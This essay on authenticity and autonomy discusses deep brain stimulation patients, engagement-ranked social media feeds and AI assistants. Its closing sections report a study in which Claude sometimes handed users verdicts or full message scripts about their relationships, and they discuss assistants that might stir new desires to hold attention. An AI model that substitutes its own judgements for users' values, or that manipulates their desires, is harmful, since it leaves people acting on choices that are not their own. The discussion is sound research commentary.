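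## The Parkinson's patient who had to choose between mania and immobility

Unlike Tess, who could think clearly about Prozac whether or not she was taking it, a 62-year-old Dutchman with Parkinson's disease could think clearly about his treatment only when his doctors reduced it, which left him unable to get out of bed.

Parkinson's disease gradually takes away control of movement. When drugs no longer help enough, doctors may offer deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place electrodes in a small region deep in the brain and connect them to a device under the skin of the chest, which sends a current through them. According to *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025), the current probably silences the nerve cells around the electrode much as destroying them would, but the cells recover when it stops. Doctors can adjust the current, and if they switch it off, most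 of its effects on mood and thinking fade within a few hours, though scars from the surgery remain.

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, report that the Dutchman became manic three years after his operation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the current, his mood returned to normal and he understood his situation again, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the range of current that worked had narrowed as the disease advanced. In the end, no setting controlled his Parkinson's symptoms without making him manic.

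The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move reasonably well and look after himself. Leentjens and colleagues considered him incompetent to decide while manic, but competent when he was not being stimulated. In that unstimulated state, he chose stimulation despite the mania, and in line with his wishes he entered the ward under a legal commitment.

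### A competent choice to become incompetent

In *Authenticity or autonomy?*, Kraemer (2013) reads the case as a dilemma between these two ideals. By "autonomous" she means mentally competent, so the man was autonomous only when he was bedridden. But she suggests that he may have felt authentic when stimulated, and may have chosen stimulation because life without it felt alien to him. If so, he could keep his autonomy or his authenticity but not both. She had already argued in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011) that feelings of alienation in such patients raise questions for their doctors as well as philosophers.

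*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, published in 2026, objects that Kraemer is speculating, because she relies on her own interpretation of the case and not on the patient's testimony. A plainer explanation is that he may have wanted to walk and dress himself, and accepted the mania as a consequence without thinking that it expressed who he was.

The patient gave his doctors one competent answer, so even if Kraemer guessed right about his motive, they did not have to choose between respecting his autonomy and respecting his authenticity. He gave up the ability to make such decisions later, as a dying patient does when she asks for heavy sedation. He was the one who had to choose which kind of life to lead, and authenticity may have been one of his reasons.

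Wardrope (2014), in *Authenticity and Autonomy in Deep-Brain Stimulation*, argues that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, so authenticity is part of autonomy rather than a rival to it. A conflict between competence and authenticity shows only that competence is not a sufficient test of autonomy. On this view, doctors can't respect a patient's autonomy just by checking that he is competent and then leaving him to decide. Wardrope recommends the more sensitive approach of some relational theorists, which in this case might mean helping the man work out which of the two lives he could recognise as his.

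Dworkin's addict, conditioned to love his habit, supports part of this, since he might pass a test of competence and still not govern himself. But if Kraemer's supposition is right, Wardrope's requirement has the awkward result that the man was never autonomous, because he was estranged from himself while bedridden and incompetent while manic. His doctors still had to act on some preference, and the one he formed with a clear head had a much better claim than any he formed while manic.

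His choice also had to remain binding once the stimulator was back on. A manic patient may well want to leave a psychiatric ward, and he had in effect agreed beforehand that others could keep him there. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang.

Someone might object that the lucid man had no right to bind the manic one if they were different people. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, thinks stimulation is very unlikely to turn a patient into a different person. On Derek Parfit's theory, psychological links such as memories and intentions connect a person over time. For the connection to be strong enough, the person must keep from day to day at least half as many links as nearly everybody keeps. The Dutchman was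 an extreme case, but he presumably still remembered his family, his illness and why he was on the ward.

It is more troubling that he could no longer change his mind, as a patient who asks her son to decide for her still can. The doctors could let him do so by turning the current down from time to time and asking him again. Each check would leave him immobile for some hours, and he could decide while lucid how often it was worth it.

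### Values that last

Neither Kraemer's dilemma nor Wardrope's reply shows how anyone could tell whether the man on the ward was the authentic one. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) proposes looking at a person's values. On this account, a person values something if she believes that it is good and gives her a reason to pursue it, so a mere craving doesn't count. Her true self consists of those values and rational beliefs that are compatible with one another.

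This idea comes from the philosopher Laura Ekstrom, who gives three reasons for identifying a person with such values. The person has good grounds for them, so they tend to last. She can defend them against challenges, and she feels comfortable owning them.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu count a change in a person's values as authentic if she can understand it in the light of something she valued before and still values. Their example is Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. This moves him because he already thought such a death bad, which gives him a reason of his own to stop being a miser. A man who cared only about money could have watched the same scenes and found no reason to change. Any value can be revised in this way, as long as the person keeps others that give her a reason for the change.

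The appeal to lasting values is meant to answer a complaint by Alexandre Erler and the psychiatrist Tony Hope about theories like Frankfurt's. They object that a patient struggling to tell which of her desires are hers gets little help from hearing that whichever one she endorses will be authentic. On the coherence account, she can check her endorsement by asking how she came to it and whether it fits the rest of what she has cared about.

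Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu also separate values from traits. They describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who developed an extreme sex drive under stimulation and insisted that his partner satisfy it. Once he was back to his normal self, he realised that he couldn't control urges he didn't want. The urges were foreign to him, but his values were intact, so he could judge whether better movement was worth them. Apathy is more worrying, since a patient may ask to continue the treatment because he no longer cares what it has done to him. They would give such a preference much less weight, especially if he says something different when the stimulation is off.

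Mania probably changed the Dutchman's values as well as his traits, since his grandiose ideas and mounting debts came from new opinions about what was worth doing as well as new energy. Any delight he took in his life on the ward would therefore be poor evidence of what he really wanted. But if, say, he had hated depending on others all his life, his decision to leave his bed was authentic, even though much of what he did as a result was not.

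### Whether an illness can be part of someone

Anorexia nervosa is a harder case for this account, because the illness affects what a person values from the start. People with anorexia starve themselves, sometimes to death, and existing treatments often fail. Doctors have tried deep brain stimulation on a small number of patients. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, explain that the stimulation might work by changing how rewarding food is, by strengthening a patient's control over her compulsion to lose weight, or by improving her mood.

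A patient who wants to recover but can't stop exercising would govern herself better if she had more control. If she still wants above all to be thin and the current makes her crave food, she would have a desire that she rejects, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The difference between wanting and liking complicates this further. In tests of reaction time, some patients seem drawn to food without being aware of it, although they take no pleasure in it. The current might then bring out a wish that the patient already had, but she might not accept it as her own.

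Maslen and colleagues compare people with anorexia to drug addicts, who may also keep wanting what they no longer enjoy. But an addict who has stopped enjoying a drug rarely has any other reason to value it, whereas some people with anorexia think thinness is worth pursuing for its own sake, whether or not they enjoy it.

Patients themselves disagree about how the illness relates to them. Erler and Hope distinguish five positions:

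- The healthy self is the real one, and the disorder is an intruder.
- Whatever medication produces is inauthentic.
- The disorder is part of who the person is.
- The person has two selves, and both are authentic.
- Authenticity doesn't matter, only which life is better.

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues have argued that an extreme wish to be thin is never authentic, because it is a "pathological value" that belongs to the illness. This gives doctors a clear rule, but Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu object that it also lets doctors, rather than the patient, decide which values are hers. They think the answer varies from person to person. A woman who has been ill for many years may have developed a character in which low weight fits with everything else she values, and her wish to be thin may then be authentic. They wouldn't rely on what she says at a given moment, since people with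 anorexia often waver. They would ask why she wants to be thin, whether her reasons have any basis in reality, and how the wish relates to her other values.

But an illness can produce coherence by removing whatever conflicts with it. A woman who has been ill since she was fourteen may have lost the friends who urged her to eat and given up every activity that needed strength. If her values now fit together, that may only be because the others are gone. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu can reply that they also look at how she arrived at her values. If she once loved swimming and her friends, and gave them up without a reason she could have defended at the time, the change fails their test. This reply works well for someone who became ill as an adult, but less well for someone who had hardly begun to form values of her own.

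They admit that their account gives no easy answer if a patient has two coherent outlooks, one in which she wants recovery and one in which she doesn't. She has to choose between them, and every value she might appeal to belongs to one or the other. But if she asks for stimulation because she wants to be free of the illness, and it works, she can recognise the change as one she had reason to seek, even though electrodes rather than arguments brought it about.

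### The present self and the life story

Philosophers Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who had discussed the same kind of patient, think that authenticity depends on what a person is like now, not on continuity with her past. If a woman has had obsessions and compulsions for many years, keeping them might best fit her life story, but losing them might better serve her real self. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu accept the example, since a person can reject a large part of her own history. A compulsive hand-washer may be desperate to stop, whereas a successful academic may value his obsession with detail. But they ask what anyone could check a person's present values against if only the present counts.

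For patients who waver between two outlooks, Nyholm and O'Neill suggest relying on values that most people regard as sensible, whether or not they hold those values themselves. They think that if one outlook fits such values and the other is far from them, the first is more likely to express the patient's true self. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu reply by quoting Mill, who thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own. They fear that doctors will impose their own view of what is good for a patient and call it her autonomy.

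The experiments on Pierpont's story support this fear, because observers readily found in a stranger's true self whatever they already approved of. In *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017), a reply to a paper with the same main title, Nyholm and O'Neill advise families to let the patient decide what shared values mean to her, since she may feel alienated if others impose values on her. The advice is sensible, but other people still decide which values count as shared.

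Other theories centre on the patient's life story. The American philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that people become who they are by understanding their lives as stories. In such a story, the person must be able to explain why things happened as they did, and her explanation must fit the facts. A sudden change caused by a machine interrupts the story, but a patient can often resume it by remembering that she chose the operation and why. Schechtman suggests that patients and their families start working on the next chapter before the surgery.

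Baylis (2011), in *I Am Who I Am*, stresses that other people help to tell a person's life story and that major events change everyone. She concludes that stimulation doesn't generally threaten a person's identity, except when it takes away their power to shape their own life, as when it causes compulsive gambling. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert take a similar view. They argue that people also have to revise their life stories after a divorce or the death of a partner, so what matters is whether a patient experiences the revision as disruptive or liberating.

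De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, find these theories too permissive. "This is a side effect" and "this is who I really am" may both make good stories about the same change, and the theories give a patient no way to choose between them. There is also a practical danger that a doctor who helps a patient accept a change as part of her story might not notice that the device needs adjusting. This second objection is the stronger one, because a widow can only revise her story, but a doctor can often reverse an electrode's effects.

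### Eighteen people with obsessive-compulsive disorder

De Haan and colleagues asked patients how they judged such changes. They interviewed 18 people in the Netherlands who had electrodes implanted in their brains to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes intrusive thoughts and a compulsion to repeat acts such as washing or checking. No other treatment had helped them enough. The interviews took place between six months and more than seven years after the operation. The researchers asked participants whether they had changed as a person and let them decide what that meant.

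Thirteen felt more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself. A woman the researchers call Lea said her compulsions used to come first, with Lea behind them, and that now Lea was in front. The woman who felt less herself had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. A therapist who had known her since she was fifteen confirmed that this was new. Until her doctors changed the settings, the patient also had a sex drive so strong that she felt as if somebody else were standing next to her.

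Stimulation removed many of Janet's symptoms, but she began to speak her mind, lost friends over it and took less interest in other people. She disliked some of these changes and sometimes wondered whether this was still her. On the whole she thought it was, and that the OCD had made her adjust too much to others. People tend to find their good actions more authentic, but Janet's case shows that someone can disapprove of a trait and still consider it her own, though she could be wrong about that.

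Adrian's OCD began when he was thirteen and lasted almost half a century. Stimulation soon rid him of about 95 per cent of his compulsions. He became open and talkative, and began listening to Johnny Cash instead of the Rolling Stones. He thinks he is becoming the man he would have been without the illness, partly because he has noticed himself doing things his father did. His wife is glad that he suffers less, but says he isn't the man she married. He talks to strangers in shops and doesn't notice when he annoys people. When the doctors tried other settings, the compulsions came back.

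Most participants who tried to decide what belonged to them compared themselves with how they had been before the illness, or asked relatives who remembered. Adrian had hardly any life before the illness to compare with, and his wife had never known him without it, so neither can settle who he would have been. They could more easily find out whether he had always wished to be at ease in company, the sort of question Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu would ask. If he had, his new sociability fulfils an old wish, though his wife may still reasonably find it hard to live with.

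Participants generally reported that their convictions and outlook had stayed the same but that they behaved differently with other people. If authenticity is judged by lasting values, this supports those who felt more themselves. But the study can't show how often patients feel this way, because the researchers looked for people with varied experiences and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were good at describing theirs. Participants also had psychotherapy along with the stimulation, and some of the changes might follow from any recovery after decades of illness.

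### How often personality changes

Interviews with Parkinson's patients have produced gloomier results. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported that 19 of 29 patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. One said, "I don't feel like myself anymore," a remark philosophers have often discussed since. Later studies suggest that reports of change depend partly on whom researchers ask. De Haan and colleagues report that Lewis and colleagues found that 6 of 27 patients (22 per cent) thought they had changed, compared with 44 per cent of caregivers. In a study of 40 patients by Pham and colleagues, relatives noticed that patients had become more likely to act without thinking ahead, but the patients did not. Either stimulation had dulled the patients' awareness of their own behaviour, or the relatives were more bothered by ordinary changes in somebody they had been caring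 for.

Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that ethicists had exaggerated the problem. They found that only 12.5 per cent of the first-hand studies gave significant support to a link between stimulation and changes in personality, identity or related features of the self. None of the eight primary studies of such changes had a control group. Patients might feel unlike themselves because they have suddenly recovered after years of disability and don't know how to live without it, or because their other symptoms had hidden a psychiatric problem.

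Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that such changes are fairly rare and that philosophers should say so. But they doubt that the trials Gilbert wants would reveal the cause. Researchers can compare the same patient with the current on and off. If he moves better and feels unlike himself only when it is on, the current may have changed him directly, or he may have changed because he could suddenly move. To tell which, researchers would need another group of patients who had recovered just as much without stimulation. Few such people exist, because doctors mostly offer stimulation when nothing else has worked.

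They add that the cause often doesn't matter much to the patient. If he no longer recognises himself, that is a reason to help him, whatever the cause. They are right that he needs help, but the cause matters for deciding what kind. Lowering the current may relieve a man it has made impulsive, but it will only bring back the tremor of a man bewildered by his recovery.

According to Pugh, Bluhm and colleagues think that mania like the Dutchman's raises different concerns from what ordinary patients go through, not just stronger ones. If they are right, his case is a poor guide to the experience of a patient who can walk again after surgery and whose marriage has to adjust. The evidence is still thin. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review of ten years of work, covers 77 publications. Only two were original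 articles with quantitative data, ten were interview studies, and the other 65 were reviews, commentaries and similar texts.

### Asking twice

The current can affect a decision even when the patient is competent. Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, who has an electrode for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that might remove it. With the current on, her mood is low and she chooses the simple operation. With it off, she feels more confident and chooses the harder one. Either way, she understands the options, weighs them and can explain her choice.

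Meier and D'Sa recommend that doctors offer such patients the chance to decide once in each state. If the answers agree, nobody need worry about the current's effect on the decision. If they differ, the doctors could follow the answer the patient gives in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest. They could also write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or look for a treatment she would accept in both. Meier and D'Sa don't choose among these options. Showing Ruth her reasons seems the best place to start because it lets her settle the disagreement herself, although she will always be in one state or the other when she decides.

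They also warn against assuming that the answer a patient gives with the device off is the authentic one. After several years the device may have become part of how a person lives, and Lea would surely say that her decisions were more her own when it was working.

Doctors normally test only whether a patient is competent. Under a Dutch guideline, *richtlijn beslisvaardigheid en wilsbekwaamheid*, they should presume competence, judge it separately for each decision, and demand more of the patient when the consequences are graver. The philosopher Lucie White argued in 2018 that a test of competence should also include a condition of authenticity, especially when the stakes are high. Without one, doctors can easily mistake their strong disagreement with a patient's choice for evidence that she is incompetent. For instance, a lifelong Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may seem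 irrational to a surgeon, but her refusal plainly comes from values she has held for decades.

Used in this way, authenticity protects the patient. But a doctor could use the same requirement against a woman who converted last month, or against anybody who has changed her mind about what makes life worth living. To apply it fairly, the doctor would also have to tell which values are authentic. Jesper Ahlin Marceta, another philosopher, argued in 2018 that no method can reliably do this, and that doctors should therefore leave authenticity out of informed consent. A year later he took a more practical approach. He set out factors that indicate when a decision is inauthentic and applied them to anorexia. Doctors can look for these warning signs without a full theory of the self.

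A decision that reverses when someone adjusts the stimulator is an unusually clear sign of this kind. It shows that the current affects the decision, but not which answer is the patient's own. That is a good reason to tell Ruth what has happened, give her more time and ask her again, but not to choose for her. Meier and D'Sa hold that doctors may inform and advise a competent patient but can't insist that she change her settings, and that she keeps her right to decide even if she refuses.

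The same restraint protected the Dutchman. A doctor who wanted to keep him lucid could have argued that he was not himself when he chose, because months of lying in bed had made him desperate enough to accept mania. That might have been true, but he understood both options, had lived in both states, and was the one who would have to spend his remaining years in one of them.

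## The feed that learns what a user will click

The Dutchman's doctors asked him what he wanted at a time when he could think clearly, but social media companies seldom ask their users. Their software shows each user what it predicts she will click on or watch. Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, argues in *Recommended Selves* (2026) that such feeds make it harder for people to be authentic in one way and easier in another.

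### How a post reaches the top

Suppose Marta opens her feed to keep up with friends and local news. She also tends to stop at videos of strangers shouting at each other in car parks, and wishes she didn't.

The software first removes posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows the rest, perhaps millions, to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each one, and adjusts the order, for instance so that one person's posts don't fill the screen. The scores depend on how similar users have behaved with similar posts. To decide which users are similar, the software gives more weight to their past behavior than to their age or location.

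Brown reports a simplified formula from a guide by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, in which Pr stands for probability:

Score = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

The table applies the formula to two posts, using invented predictions and measuring viewing time in minutes.

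| Prediction about Marta or the post | Weight | Car-park quarrel | Local report on the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes it | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| She comments | 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| She shares it | 10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Viewing time | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **1.84** | **1.28** |

Marta is six times as likely to press "like" on the report as on the quarrel, but the feed ranks the quarrel higher because she will probably watch it for half a minute. That viewing time adds 2 points to the quarrel's score, compared with only 0.8 for the report. Without viewing time, the report would score 0.48 and the quarrel −0.16. The formula lowers the scores of posts that the platform considers bad for anyone, but it has no term for whether Marta wants to be someone who watches quarrels.

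### Reading behaviour as preference

Brown thinks authenticity has several dimensions, so one person can be more authentic than another in one respect and less so in another. He discusses two. Volitional alignment means acting on desires one endorses, in Frankfurt's sense. A lawyer who wants to be a painter but chose her career to please her parents lacks it. Self-understanding means knowing which desires one endorses, or knowing enough about oneself to form suitable desires. The lawyer can't achieve volitional alignment until she sees that she doesn't endorse her wish to please her parents.

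Brown argues that feeds frustrate volitional alignment by design, because they treat behaviour as preference. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in the 1970s that nobody can tell, just by watching a smoker light up, whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of buying another pack. Likewise, if Marta stays on a video for twelve seconds, she may have enjoyed it, hated it, or thought it a waste of time but found it hard to look away, or her husband may have been talking to her. The software records twelve seconds in every case and will probably show her more videos of that kind.

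Brown also cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their smartphone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Many people evidently spend more time on their phones than they think they should.

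In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how far Twitter's feed departed from what 806 users said they wanted to see. They collected the ten posts that Twitter's software would have shown each person first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each post, whether the person wanted to see others like it.

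Overall, people slightly preferred the software's choices to the most recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). Among political posts, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18. The political posts that the software chose were much angrier, and its choices as a whole made readers feel worse about the other political side. So Brown goes too far when he says that feeds built on behaviour can't track what users want on reflection. On most subjects, the software's choices matched what users wanted no worse than the newest posts did, and the clearest mismatch was over politics.

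Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person would have seen if the software had ranked the same twenty or so posts by that person's answers. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Posts that attacked the other side were about as common as before. The researchers caution that they had few posts to choose from, and Twitter's software had already picked half of them. Even so, people who had time to think about each post still approved of insults to their opponents.

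Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24, all of whom engaged with posts they didn't endorse, to design a news feed for an imaginary person using the values they thought should guide it. Participants found their own feeds more satisfying and better in quality than one built to maximise engagement, and their feeds drew on more reliable news sources. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers had excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences. Participants were also choosing for somebody else, and the Shanghai survey about cancer showed how differently people choose for others and for themselves.

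### Whether Marta's problem is one of authenticity

When Marta watches a quarrel and wishes she hadn't, she has failed to govern herself. Whether she has also failed to be true to herself depends on whether her wish to stop is more her own than her taste for quarrels. Brown assumes the wish is more her own, because he thinks second-order desires make up a person's real self. Huck's sympathy for Jim is a counterexample, because it was part of his real self even though he never endorsed it.

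If Mark Pierpont had lingered over photographs of men, a feed would have shown him more of them, against his settled wish. His attraction to men was as much his as his faith, though by Brown's first standard the feed would have made him less authentic. It would certainly have made it harder for him to live by what he had decided. That is a complaint about autonomy, and he could have made it without anyone having to say which was the real Pierpont.

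Brown relies on Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who discuss a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel stressed, useless or a failure. An advertiser could use this to reach them when they are easiest to persuade. Dworkin's condition of procedural independence is meant to rule out that kind of influence. It would also exclude a case that Brown's standard misses. Suppose a platform convinced Marta, through months of carefully chosen posts, that watching quarrels is a brave way of facing human nature. Her desires would then be perfectly aligned, but only because the platform had manipulated her.

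Feeds can also threaten authenticity, though more slowly. After three years of quarrels, Marta may have stopped caring about the river and her friends' news, and may no longer mind. Her volitional alignment would have improved, because she no longer has the wish she used to fail to act on. A friend who remembers what she used to care about could still say that she has lost something of herself. Beauvoir's account of how repeated action settles into character explains this better than Frankfurt's does. Researchers on computer use also tend to separate the two dangers. For example, *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers, lists risks to autonomy separately from risks to identity.

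### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown's second conclusion is more hopeful. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown also imagines Hao, who has been with his wife since his early twenties and has come to give little thought to his attraction to men. When his feed fills with posts aimed at gay and bisexual people, he concludes that he behaves like one of them and starts to think about what his bisexuality means to him.

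The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who ask software about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Doyle's example is a wristband that guesses its wearer's mood from her voice. It would be odd for her to announce that she is angry based on the band's guess. Brown replies that House and Hao didn't rely on the software for an answer. It prompted a question, which they answered themselves. Brown is right, and people often learn about themselves from less likely sources, such as a stranger's remark.

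His two conclusions are harder to combine, because the first relies on behaviour being a poor guide to what people want and the second on it being a useful guide to who they are. They fit together best if clicks reveal what attracts someone but not whether she endorses the attraction. On that reading, House's viewing habits revealed an attraction she hadn't recognised, and she still had to decide what to do about it. But if a desire can be truly hers before she has endorsed it, volitional alignment can't be a complete test of whether she is being herself.

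A feed can also mislead users about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, who notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like one, and sees less of her relatives. But the software chose the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, so she may have distanced herself from her family to fight a side of herself that doesn't exist. Hao could be making the same mistake if he lives in the Castro, San Francisco's best-known gay neighbourhood.

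Brown therefore wants platforms to explain what they mean by "users like you", and to let people say what they want to see. Explaining is difficult because the software finds patterns too complicated for anyone to describe simply. Letting people say what they want is easier. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), for example, describes a way of reordering a person's feed by the values she rates highest on a questionnaire. But House would never have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests that a platform could tell a user which group's interests she seems to share and ask whether she would like more of the same. That would have helped House, but it would have helped Farah only if the platform had also told her that the guess came from her address.

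### Hiring with software, searching for a career

Marta can at least see what she is watching. Brett Karlan, another philosopher, is concerned with people who can't see how software has shaped a decision. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, he calls a decision authentic if it follows the ideals the person reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time, and argues that algorithm-aided decisions will often fail this test. Hallie, a manager who cares about hiring fairly, uses software to cut more than 250 applications to fifteen and hires someone good. But the software has probably rejected equally good applicants for unfair reasons. She could have asked a human assistant how he chose and then refused to use his selection. Karlan thinks the danger is greatest when a decision is complex, the software plays a substantial part in it, its workings are hidden, and the user knows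 little about such software.

Hallie has reason to be upset, but it seems wrong to call her untrue to herself. She acted on her ideal and failed to achieve it because she didn't know what the software was doing. A cook who serves nuts to an allergic guest because of a wrong label will feel terrible, but nobody would say he had betrayed his values. Karlan takes regret like Hallie's as evidence that the decision was inauthentic, but it is poor evidence because people also regret causing harm by accident.

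Karlan describes two cases about Georgia, a graduate student who is deciding between philosophy and law school. In the first, some law schools have secretly paid Google to favour articles that recommend law. In the second, nobody has paid, but the search engine happens to show her the same articles. Karlan wants to say that only the first is worrying. Yet in both cases Georgia wanted a wide range of opinions and didn't get it, and the software is equally complicated and obscure. The first case differs because somebody set out to steer her, which is a matter of autonomy.

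Karlan doubts this, because the articles gave Georgia genuine reasons. But people can steer someone by choosing which genuine reasons she sees. If the manager had shown the nurse only arguments in favor of the management post, he would have been steering her too, even if all of them were true.

### Desires that arrive before the person

Georgia began with a question of her own, but Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, consider AI assistants that act before a person has worked out what she wants, by choosing her dinner at a new restaurant or her outfit for a date with someone the software also chose. They call this interception. They think people form their desires through their dealings with others and with the world, so an assistant that acts first helps form them.

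They foresee two ways this could go wrong. An assistant might learn a person's habits and cater to them so well that she hardly notices when she wants something different. They call the result the "essentialist self 2.0" because it treats her present preferences as fixed. Or an assistant designed to hold her attention might try out ways of arousing new desires in her. Advertisers have long done this, but an assistant could do it continuously and for each person separately.

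On the self-discovery view, the first of these matters less, since an assistant that correctly predicts what Marta wants has only saved her time. But if the desire doesn't exist yet, there is nothing for the prediction to get right. If she accepts the fish and enjoys it, she may become someone who orders fish. The software will count that as a success, as it would have if she had accepted the lamb and enjoyed it. So a good record of predictions doesn't show that an assistant has an accurate picture of who she is.

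Schiller and colleagues, following Frankfurt, also doubt whether a person can fully own an action that an assistant planned or carried out for her. This depends on what she does with the plan. Unlike an electrode, an assistant makes suggestions that she can examine and refuse, and people have always acted on suggestions from friends. The danger is greater when an assistant acts without showing her the alternatives, because then she has nothing to refuse. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

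### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for signs of three things: false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't authentic to the user, and actions that don't fit the user's values. For example, someone who values a local forest might let an assistant talk her into putting economic needs first. Or she might keep her view but, short of time, send in a comment drafted by the assistant that doesn't express it.

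To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out those where the question didn't arise, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a separate check, its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary.

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
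|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. Typically a user asked whether her partner was manipulative or what she should text him, and Claude gave a verdict or a complete script. Users seldom objected. Anthropic stresses that users asked for this, and that Claude complied when it could have helped them work out their own view.

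These are rates of risk. The researchers couldn't see what users really valued, so they counted conversations in which users handed over a judgement or a decision. That count is closer to a measure of autonomy than of authenticity, but it is a rough one, since a patient who tells her doctor to talk to her son also hands over a decision. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't always harmful. But they also assume that each person must discover her values for herself, which would count against the women who took their questions to Mona in the Cairo mosques.

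The researchers also looked for users who reported harm. About 1 in 5,500 conversations showed signs that a user had acted against her own values. Some users had sent a lover or relative messages that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. This could mean that Claude never changed anyone's values, or that it changed them so thoroughly that users saw nothing to regret.

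Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risk more favorably than average, but rated the ones where they had apparently acted against their values much lower. This may not mean that people like handing over a decision until they see that the result isn't theirs, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret, which made low ratings almost inevitable. People also tend to find their good actions more authentic than their bad ones. A woman whose message ended in a quarrel may say that it wasn't her, when she would have been happy to call the same message her own if it had brought an apology. To separate disappointment with the outcome from a sense that the message wasn't theirs, researchers would have to ask users some months later whether they still stand by what they sent, and include the ones who got the answer they hoped for.
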